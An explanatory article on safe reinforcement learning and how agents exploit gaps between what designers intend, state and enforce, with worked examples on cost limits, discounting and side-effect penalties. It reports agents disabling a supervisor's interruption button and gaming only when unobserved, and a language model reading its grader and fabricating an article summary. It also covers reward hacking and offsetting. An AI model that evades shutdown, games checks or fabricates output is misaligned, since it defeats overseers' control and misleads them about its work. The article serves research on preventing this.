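# How learning agents exploit gaps in cost functions, shields and sandboxes

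## What a safety limit intends, states and enforces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings (the *environment*), receives a number that grades the result (the *reward*), and over many attempts shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and control fusion reactors, and now use it to teach language models to reason and write code. Designers often want to stop the agent from doing certain things to earn reward, so they add limits. They penalize the agent for harm, filter its actions, or restrict what it can reach. But an agent can keep to a limit exactly as written and still do what its designer wanted to prevent.

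### One robot and its reward

A warehouse robot, for example, might earn one point for each parcel it brings to the loading dock, and its designer might tell it not to hit people. At any moment the robot is in some *state* (its position, its load, and where the shelves and workers are), and it chooses an *action*, such as driving forward or waiting. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its *policy*. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and *training* means adjusting that network after each batch of attempts so that actions that earn more points become more likely.

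The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.) The agent's job is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as a sum over time:

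r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a delivery ten steps away is worth about a third of a delivery now.

No term in that sum concerns people. If clipping a worker's heel loses no points and saves two seconds a trip, a policy that clips heels has the higher return, and training will tend towards it.

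The robot also starts out ignorant, so it has to *explore* by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to take the best action it knows most of the time and a random one now and then. García and Fernández note that most such methods are "blind to the risk of actions". They treat a random turn into a crowded aisle the same as a random turn into an empty one.

### Where a limit can sit

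Researchers worried about this long before language models. García and Fernández trace risk-sensitive methods back to 1972 and sort the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Sorting methods by where the limit sits in the system is more useful for finding gaps.

A safety limit can be written as a *cost function*, which assigns a number to unsafe behaviour at each step and keeps it separate from the reward. The agent must then maximise return while keeping its expected total cost under a threshold (a setup researchers call a constrained MDP). For the warehouse robot, each contact with a person might add one unit of cost, with the expected total limited to a tenth of a unit per shift. The agent can still take the harmful action, but doing so adds to its total cost.

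A limit can also be a *shield*, a component between the agent and the world that checks each action and blocks or replaces the ones it classifies as unsafe. For example, a separate braking circuit might override the robot's motor. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a simple precursor, a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever the ground is too close. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but they doubt that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent running a power grid.

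A limit can also be built into the agent's surroundings. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. The robot's equivalents are a fence around its aisles and a network account that can read the order list but not edit it.

### Intended, stated, enforced

"Do not hit people" is short for a much longer list of prohibitions that nobody has written out. The designer would also object if the robot toppled a shelf onto someone or trapped a packer in a corner. The *intended limit* is everything the designer wants the agent not to do, written down or not. The *stated limit* is what a formula, specification or instruction forbids, such as "never come within one metre of a person at more than walking pace". The *enforced limit* is what the code, filter or network settings actually prevent or penalise. Suppose the only enforcement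 in this warehouse is a scanner on the robot's front bumper that cuts the motor when it detects a person-sized object within a metre.

Computer security researchers made this distinction first. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) sets out to define the insider threat, an employee who misuses legitimate access, using a four-level hierarchy of policies borrowed from Carlson. In its example, the ideal policy lets Yasmin read medical records to treat patients. A computer can identify accounts and actions but not persons or purposes, so the rule it applies is that the account *yasmin* may read records. If Yasmin reads them to sell them to insurers, she violates the ideal policy without breaking any access rule. Bishop and colleagues say an insider threat exists wherever someone has more privileges at a lower level of the hierarchy than at a higher one.

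Carlson's top level, the ideal policy, corresponds to the intended limit, and the bottom level, what is actually possible on the running system, corresponds to the enforced one. Between them, he has two levels where the warehouse example has only the stated limit: the policies a given system could express, and the policy an administrator configured. The extra level helps distinguish holes caused by careless configuration, which a more careful engineer would close, from holes caused by limits on what the mechanism can express. For example, a scanner that measures distance cannot detect that a worker has no room left to step back, however well it is tuned.

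### The gap as a set difference

Write *I* for the set of behaviours the designer would accept, *S* for the set that the stated limit allows, and *E* for the set that the enforced limit allows. A behaviour here is a whole course of action, since harmless moves can add up to a harmful one. Then there are two gaps:

- *S* \ *I*, what the stated limit allows and the designer would not accept;
- *E* \ *I*, what the enforced limit allows and the designer would not accept.

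The backslash means "minus", so *E* \ *I* is everything in *E* that is not in *I*. Reversing into a worker at speed is in *E* \ *I* because the robot's front scanner does not detect it, but it is not in *S* \ *I* because the written rule forbids it. Shoving a shelf onto somebody two metres away is in both sets.

The opposite error is *I* \ *E*, acceptable behaviour that the limit blocks. For example, the robot halts for a coat on a hook, which delays its parcels. Designers trade these errors against each other, and they can always close every gap by forbidding everything. Leike and colleagues faced this problem when they designed scores for their test worlds. An agent that does nothing is safe in all of them, but it can score lower than an agent that completes the task unsafely.

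*I* is the awkward term in the formula. An engineer can inspect *S* on paper and *E* in the machine, but the set of acceptable behaviours exists mostly in people's tendency to object when something bad happens. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that the false assumptions behind such gaps are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer". People therefore tend to discover gaps by watching an agent do something they dislike, though sometimes they like what it does. Krakovna and colleagues put a robot arm that cheats at stacking blocks on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that there is no objective way to tell where on the spectrum a new behaviour falls.

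A gap has no effect by itself. An *exploit* is behaviour inside a gap that the agent's training or reasoning selected because it served the reward or the task. Leike and colleagues built a small example set in a warehouse. The agent has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor, and half the time an interruption freezes it there for the rest of the episode. The interruption represents a supervisor stopping the robot before it runs into a worker. A button off to one side disables the interruption. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per time step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

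Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and pressing the button adds four. If the agent doesn't press it, it scores 40 points in half its episodes and −100 in the other half, an average of −30. If it does, it scores 36 every time. Any method that maximises return will therefore learn to press the button, even if nobody programmed the agent to avoid being stopped. Leike and colleagues trained two then-standard agents in worlds of this type, where the visible reward differs from the designer's hidden score. Both agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers grant that this may seem unfair to an agent that never observes the hidden score, but they expect the same situation to arise in real safety-critical uses.

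Compliance can be just as accidental. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of the same worlds. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored near the maximum for leaving the interruption alone, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that it had picked up the item.

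### Accidents, reward hacks and exploits

Suppose the warehouse manager finds three problems in one week. On Monday the robot, still learning, tries a fast turn around a blind corner for the first time and hits a packer. On Wednesday she notices that it has been carrying one parcel in and out all morning, because the dock counter adds a point whenever a parcel crosses the line. On Friday she sees it doing its rounds in reverse, because the scanner that makes it stop for people faces forward.

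Monday's case was an *exploration accident*. The limit was sensible, and the robot broke it because it had not yet learned to avoid doing so. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Wednesday's case was *reward hacking*, which exploits a flaw in what the reward measures and need not involve a safety limit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track and circled forever hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more dangerous example, a drone that earns reward for covering users and hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low. On Friday, the robot exploited a gap in a limit. The deliveries were real and the reward counted them correctly, but the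 scanner failed.

The repairs differ too. Practice in a simulator would have helped on Monday, an honest parcel count on Wednesday, a rear scanner on Friday.

More training should reduce the robot's collisions at corners, since a robot penalized for collisions learns to slow down. It will not fix a scanner with a blind side or a wrong objective, which Amodei and colleagues note gives harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Training can also fail to prevent accidents when the reward matches what the designer wants, as it does in one of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, where the agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into water. Their smaller models treated water as the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. Each step loses a point, so entering the water quickly scored better than wandering about, and training reinforced the mistake.

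The line between a reward hack and an exploit is even less clear. If the designer subtracts a collision cost from the reward, any gap in that cost is also a gap in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call the whole area *specification gaming*, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories from across machine learning, separates gamed training signals from broken environmental constraints, but describes its categories as somewhat overlapping.

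### Search across training, search within a run

An agent can find a gap through policy updates over many training attempts, without having to work out that the gap exists. Some of the reversing robot's attempts happened to include reversing. Those attempts had fewer stops and more deliveries, so the algorithm made reversing more likely. After a few thousand repetitions, the policy had settled on reversing, which exploits the scanner's blind spot, although nothing at any step represented the blind spot as such.

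Atari and gridworld agents found their exploits during training, but a trained language model can also search for exploits within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. It reads an error message, considers what else is available, tries something, and reads the next message. For example, a model that finds a Docker server broken halfway through a task can look for another way in.

Çağatan and Zhao show both in the same small worlds. In their Absent Supervisor world, a shortcut carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can tell whether one is. Before training, four small open models scored near the minimum, and their visible reward matched their hidden safety score. Çağatan and Zhao then trained the models by sampling several attempts and making the better ones more likely. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, ended at about 40 points of visible reward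 and about 25 on the hidden score. Models whose prompts urged them to explore took longer to converge on the shortcut, but they still did.

The evidence for search within a run is thinner. In a gridworld version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile for reward, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. But this was a poor exploit, averaging only about 9 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and scored 24. The prompts also left out the purpose of the game. When another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which suggests that a good part of the failure came from missing instructions.

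*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In one of the paper's tests, a model has to complete a batch of small jobs, one of which has an empty instruction file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, opened the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

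The two kinds of search strengthen each other. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the trained model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Greater competence explains part of the increase, since some models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to game them before the training. Reasoning longer within a run had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less with more reasoning on at least one test.

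## Cost functions that are satisfied while harm is done

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract points from the agent's reward for it. The warehouse robot might earn one point per parcel and lose five for touching a person, but the designer has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the robot keeps hitting people, and if it is too large, the robot may never learn to leave the dock. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. They prefer to write the requirement as a limit on a number kept separate from the reward. The constrained MDP (CMDP), which Altman set out in the 1990s, does this, and they proposed that the field standardise on it.

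### A running price on cost

With c for the cost at each step and d for the threshold, the agent in a CMDP must

maximise 𝔼[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to 𝔼[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here 𝔼 means the average over all episodes the policy might produce. A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own threshold, and leave out the discount factor γ if episodes have a fixed length.

Many algorithms solve this by turning the limit back into a penalty whose size they adjust during training. They look for

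max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets how many points the agent loses per unit of cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and λ is 0.1. If the last batch of episodes averaged a cost of 60, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to the excess of 35, perhaps to 0.45. If the next batch averages 15, it lowers λ, perhaps to 0.35. So whenever the agent's average cost falls well below the limit, the penalty for harm shrinks and training pushes the cost back up.

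The policy that earns the most reward within a cost limit often uses the whole allowance. Suppose the limit is 25, a cautious policy earns 50 points at an expected cost of 10, and a reckless one earns 100 at a cost of 60. A robot that tosses a weighted coin at the start of each shift, and runs the reckless policy 30% of the time, has an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected return of 65. As long as some more rewarding policy exceeds the limit, a policy below the limit can earn more by sometimes switching to it. The exception is a task where the most rewarding policy is already within the limit, so the limit has no effect. Ray and colleagues defend the threshold on the grounds that a system usually reaches a point where reducing cost no longer makes it meaningfully safer. Using the whole allowance is then harmless, provided the designer has chosen the right threshold and cost function.

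A *missed limit* occurs when the agent exceeds the stated limit, usually because the algorithm wrongly estimated how much cost a policy would accumulate. A *wrong limit* occurs when the agent stays within the stated limit but people still get hurt, because that limit allows things that the intended one forbids. Better algorithms fix missed limits, but they can make a wrong limit more harmful because they are better at finding the most rewarding policy within it.

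### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is the benchmark Ray and colleagues built to accompany their proposal, and much of the later work on cost limits uses it or a descendant. In its simulated rooms, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The robot is a simple rolling point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. The rooms contain zones to keep out of, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and the layout changes every episode. At each step the cost is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the experiments set the limit at 25, so a robot could act unsafely for an average of 25 steps per episode and still meet the limit.

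Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with no limit, then again with a Lagrange multiplier. They also tried constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates at every update how far it can change the policy without breaking the limit. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with unsafe elements. A violation of 0 means the agent met the limit, and 1 means it overshot by as much as PPO did with no limit.

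| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO shows a missed limit. Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors, and it surprised them, since CPO had done well on easier tasks. The two algorithms with a multiplier more or less kept to 25 but gave up two thirds or more of the return, and with Doggo they earned almost nothing. (These are three runs per environment with settings tuned by hand, so the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight.)

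The suite is now dated. A later benchmark, *GUARD*, extends it, and researchers have applied the same constrained setup to language models and physical robots. The scoring has changed less. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, and then compare return and cost. This is a sensible way to identify agents that exceed the limit, but it can't reveal whether the limit itself is wrong.

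### One bad shift in a hundred

Suppose the warehouse designer grades harm by severity, so that brushing against someone has a cost of 1 and breaking someone's leg has a cost of 2,000. The limit is an average cost of 25 per shift. Policy A takes blind corners at full speed. It breaks a packer's leg in one shift out of 100 and touches nobody in the other 99. Policy B brushes against 26 people every shift but never injures anyone. Policy A meets the limit with an average cost of 20, while Policy B exceeds it with an average of 26.

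If a broken leg really is 2,000 times as bad as a brush, then A does less harm than B and the limit has sorted them correctly. But that conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 2,000. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, observe that designers find it hard to put numbers on safety costs at all, and see no reason why designing a cost should be any easier than designing a reward. Many designers would also say they care how often the worst outcome happens, whatever the average.

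In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from a reward that predicts which answers people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a second trained model that scores harmfulness, and limits the expected value of that score (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025). In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues found that a language model can meet this limit and still give harmful answers. An answer counts as unsafe if it scores above zero, but very safe answers can have negative scores that offset the unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". For example, one answer at −10 and another at +5 average −2.5, which satisfies the limit although the second answer is harmful.

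Peng and colleagues then took a language model whose average score was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Training with a penalty on each unsafe answer, and no credit for very safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe answers. The limit itself was wrong, and this is one of the few experiments to show such an error directly, because the researchers counted unsafe answers separately from the average that the training controlled.

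*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the limit to the average rather than to each answer, on the grounds that enforcing it for every possible answer would make training focus on the single worst violation and become brittle. Peng and colleagues themselves concede that finding a model that is safe on every prompt is extremely hard and may be impossible. Their method penalises violations but is not guaranteed to remove them.

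The usual compromise is to limit the average over the worst fraction of cases, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is one of several works that use CVaR as a constraint. For policy A, the worst 5% of shifts are one at 2,000 and four at zero, which average 400. For policy B, the average is still 26. A CVaR limit of 30 therefore allows policy B, the clumsy robot, and rules out policy A, the dangerous one.

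Limiting the average cost of the worst 5% of shifts, instead of all shifts, makes serious harm rarer but still permits it. With a limit of 25, the allowed rate falls from one broken leg every 80 shifts to one every 1,600, which is about how many shifts a busy warehouse runs in a couple of years.

A designer can instead limit the probability that anything goes wrong. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) require that an episode be free of violations with at least a given probability, and that the evidence support this with a given confidence. Under their method, 298 episodes, all clean, are enough for 95% confidence that at least 99% of episodes are clean. But the rule counts a brush and a broken leg alike, so it accepts policy A, which is clean in 99% of its shifts, and rejects policy B, which is clean in none, as the plain average did.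 The designer would have to count only serious injuries and require something like 99.99%, which takes about 30,000 clean episodes to establish. Belzner and Wirsing also note that their learning procedure does not keep the agent safe during learning.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) address that last problem with a training method that handles limits on both averages and probabilities. They prove that if the starting policy is safe, violations will, with high probability, stay within a small margin throughout training. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the drone reached its waypoints without collisions. However, they acknowledge that the version they ran does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

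A limit on average cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of unsafe behavior, although a well-chosen average limit can imply a probability limit. For example, if each unsafe step costs 1, the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode can't exceed the expected number of them. An undiscounted average limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes have no unsafe steps, while a limit of 25 allows unsafe steps in every episode.

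### Late harm and short episodes

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most CMDP methods use cost accumulated over time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form to convenience, since it has the same structure as the return and can be handled with the same mathematics. That often includes the discount factor, which gives harm less weight the later it occurs.

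With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost of 100 counts as 100 at step 0, about 37 at step 100 and about 0.66 at step 500. Suppose a robot saves time by stacking a shelf badly, and the shelf falls on somebody 500 steps later. The reward for speed comes immediately and counts almost in full, while the injury adds almost nothing to the discounted cost. If the limit on total discounted cost is 25, a single harm with a cost of 100 is within the limit if it happens at step 138 or later.

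A discounted limit also permits steady harm. With this discount, the weights on all future steps add up to 100, so a limit of 25 allows an agent to be unsafe on a quarter of all steps. Over 1,000 steps that is about 250 unsafe steps, whereas the undiscounted limit in Safety Gym allows 25. An agent that does this is still within its limit, because the designer set a much looser limit than it appears to be.

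Ray and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up costs without a discount, which works when every episode has a fixed end. In a task that never ends, the total would grow forever. The 2024 survey gives cost its own discount factor, separate from the one on reward, and a designer can set it closer to 1. With a factor of 0.999, the falling shelf counts as about 61. A designer can also limit the average cost per step, but then an agent can lower its average by adding safe idle time to the shift.

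An agent can also exploit a cost function by ending the episode early, because it then stops accumulating cost. Suppose the warehouse is so crowded that every step has a cost of 1 whatever the robot does, and a shift lasts 100 steps. A robot that works the full shift accumulates a cost of 100 and exceeds the limit of 25. A robot that delivers two parcels and then drives off the edge of the loading dock at step 20 earns two points and stays within the limit, because its total cost is only 20, or 21 if the designer adds 1 for the fall, as for any other unsafe step.

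Çağatan and Zhao's smaller language models responded to the same incentive. They learned to walk into the water because each extra step lost them a point. But that penalty was part of the reward, and a demonstration with a separate cost function is harder to find. Safety Gym can't provide one, because its episodes always run for 1,000 steps. Fixing the episode length is one way to remove the incentive. The other is to add a penalty for ending early that is at least as large as the cost the agent could avoid by doing so.

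### A limit of zero

Setting the threshold d to zero closes several of these gaps at once, provided costs are never negative. Any harm that the cost function assigns a positive cost then breaks the limit, even if it is rare or happens late in an episode. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) note in *AutoCost* that strictly meeting a zero limit on expected cost amounts to being safe in every state.

When researchers trained CPO and PPO with a multiplier in Safety Gym, a cost limit of 0.5 brought the average cost down to 0.5, but with a limit of zero neither algorithm reached zero, even after training had settled. Setting the limit to −1 brought CPO to zero violations but greatly reduced its reward, and it made no difference to PPO. Adding a cost for every step towards a hazard brought CPO to zero quickly but again reduced its reward, while PPO ended up near zero and still did its task well. No cost function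 that the researchers designed by hand gave both zero violations and satisfactory reward.

So they searched for an extra cost automatically. They randomly generated 50 small neural networks, each with 41 adjustable numbers, to compute this cost from the robot's hazard sensors. They trained both algorithms with every candidate and ranked the candidates by how often the trained robots violated the original cost function. They kept the best 10% and changed these at random to produce the next generation. Once more than 10% of candidates reached zero violations, they ranked those candidates by reward to choose which to keep.

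The winning network brought both algorithms to zero violations in the search environment and in three others with different tasks or obstacles, and it also worked for the car robot. With Doggo, only PPO reached zero violations and still learned the task. In every case the robots earned less reward than before. A map of the extra cost showed that it penalized the robot for being right next to a hazard, so it acts as a safety margin. A wide margin set by hand also gave zero violations, but with much less reward. The algorithms never got the combined cost down to zero. They kept exceeding the stricter limit, but by little enough to meet the original one.

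*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the algorithms' shortfall to a statistical bias. The agent can't know the future cost of an action, so it learns a noisy estimate. When it has exceeded its cost limit, training pushes it towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is off by about 2 in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will be around 7. The agent picks that action and expects a cost of 7. It then uses the 7 to estimate the cost of the states that lead there, so the error spreads backwards.

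Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing the learned estimates with the true values, which they got by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and a refined Lagrangian method.

The remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and adds a cost to any new state that resembles them. A balancing factor increases this added cost when cost estimates are too low and reduces it when they are too high. The experiments used four navigation tasks from a 2023 successor to Safety Gym and four running tasks with a speed limit, mostly with a cost limit of 25. MICE sharply reduced violations during training, earned reward similar to or better than that of rival methods, and brought its estimates close to the true costs. Adding a fixed amount to every estimate worked less well, and adding 5 produced more violations than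 adding 3.

*AutoCost* and MICE both study agents that exceed their cost limits. In *AutoCost*, He and colleagues score their candidates against the original cost function, and in MICE, Gao and colleagues assume that the environment reports the true cost without noise. Neither experiment could therefore have shown that the cost function itself left something out. The selection step in *AutoCost* might even favour harm that the cost function omits. Among candidates with no measured violations, it keeps those with the highest reward, so it would favour candidates that led to such harm if the harm raised the reward.

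### Harm that nobody charged for

Safety Gym's cost functions omit some collisions. In the easier version of its goal task, the room contains one vase, and the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. The easier box-pushing task has a pillar that the robot can also hit at no cost. Ray and colleagues disclose this when describing the environments, but the metrics they report are return, cost and cost rate, none of which registers a collision with the vase.

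Most benchmark papers in this field measure only whether the agent exceeded the stated limit, so they can't detect when the limit itself is wrong. To catch this, researchers need a second score that the agent never trains on, like the one Leike and colleagues used in their gridworlds.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints just move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost function. They accept that errors in a cost function could produce unsafe agents. They answer that people can also teach a cost function by example, and that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking a human holds whatever the robot is building. That seems right for striking but is less clear for harms that nobody thought to list.

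Cost functions can also miss harms that depend on what happened earlier. Low and Kumar point out that the standard cost depends only on the current state and action. A robot can stop in front of a fire exit for one step without doing harm, but not for 300. If its state doesn't include how long the exit has been blocked, no per-step cost can distinguish the two cases. Low and Kumar instead learn the constraint from stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe, and they found that a policy with no summary of its own history could not fully comply with it.

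*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study how bad the outcome can get when an objective omits something that matters to a person. In the model, the world has L attributes that the person cares about, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once these are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can.

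"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles into a stable state, every attribute the robot's objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes. That would raise its score, so the world could not yet have settled.

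Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4 each, the total is 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the system stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Someone who checked only the early results would have concluded that the objective was good.

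The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must have a low enough minimum. The final outcome then falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designer included and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

The model has no separate cost function, but the argument also applies when there is one. A cost limit restricts the harms that the cost function measures, but the robot can still trade away everything that neither the reward nor the cost includes, by the same small swaps as in the first proof. A tighter limit can even strengthen the incentive to cause unmeasured harm, because it rules out easier ways of earning reward and leaves the unmeasured ones open.

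The theorem assumes that the robot optimises without ever stopping, which no trained agent does. It also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, so that neglecting one always frees resources for the rest. Many real harms don't benefit the agent in this way. The warehouse robot gains no parcels by scratching the paint, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to scratch more and more of it. The result is best read as a warning about harms that save the agent something, such as time or floor space, and that the cost function doesn't penalise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimisation converges to the wrong outcome under these assumptions, but they trained no agents.

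They also study two solutions. In one, the person keeps revising the objective to include the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. In the other, the robot must keep every attribute the objective omits at its starting value, so any gain on the objective is a real gain. Nobody can list all the omitted attributes, so designers approximate this solution by penalizing side effects, which discourages change in general.

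## Penalties on side effects and how agents satisfy them

Many of the harms that designers fail to list are changes that the task didn't require. A warehouse robot has to move parcels, but it doesn't need to topple a shelf or wedge a trolley in a doorway. A designer can therefore subtract points for any change the agent makes to the world beyond what its task requires. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this might work because people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a rule against large changes roughly matches what they want.

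### Reward minus change

Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state with which the designer compares the world, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the penalty with a vase and an omelette. Walking through a vase saves an agent only a second or two, so a modest penalty is enough to make it go around. An omelette earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however large its reward.

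The same flexibility lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) therefore put an upper bound on the task reward but not on the penalty.

The designer also has to choose β, which raises the same problem as setting the size of a collision penalty. An obvious method is to start with β so high that the agent stays idle, then lower it until the agent begins to work. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers β in fixed steps might go straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one.

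### The vase on the belt

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it penalises the agent even for changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. Agents trained with this baseline and a measure of lost options took the dish off the belt, although their task had nothing to do with sushi. Stopping other people or processes from changing things in this way is called *interference*.

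A designer can avoid this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start (the *inaction baseline*). The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline fails in another of their gridworlds, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps.

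Suppose the vase would break at step 4 if left untouched, and the agent lifts it off at step 3. For simplicity, let the penalty be 1 point for every step on which the vase's condition or place differs from that in the baseline world.

- If the agent leaves the vase safely on the floor, the two worlds differ from step 3 to step 20. It pays 18 points and ends with 32.
- If it puts the vase back at step 5 and the vase breaks at step 7, the worlds differ only from step 3 to step 6. It pays 4 points and ends with 46.
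- If it never touches the vase, it ends with 0.

So the agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting its reward and then letting the vase break. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the results of its own work to return the world to the baseline. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help. With a penalty of β per step, saving the vase earns 50 − 18β and putting it back earns 50 − 4β, so putting it back is better for every positive β. When β is above 12.5, the agent earns most by leaving the vase on the belt from the start.

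The sums are illustrative, but the behaviour comes from an experiment. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with each penalty at eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the weight that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. On a scale where 1 means saving the vase and 0 means breaking it, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, agents scored 0 under most measures of deviation because the penalty led them to break the vase.

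The exceptions were measures that penalise only permanent losses. An agent can always put a vase back on a belt, so these measures don't penalise lifting it off, and the agent has no penalty to offset.

### Comparing one step at a time

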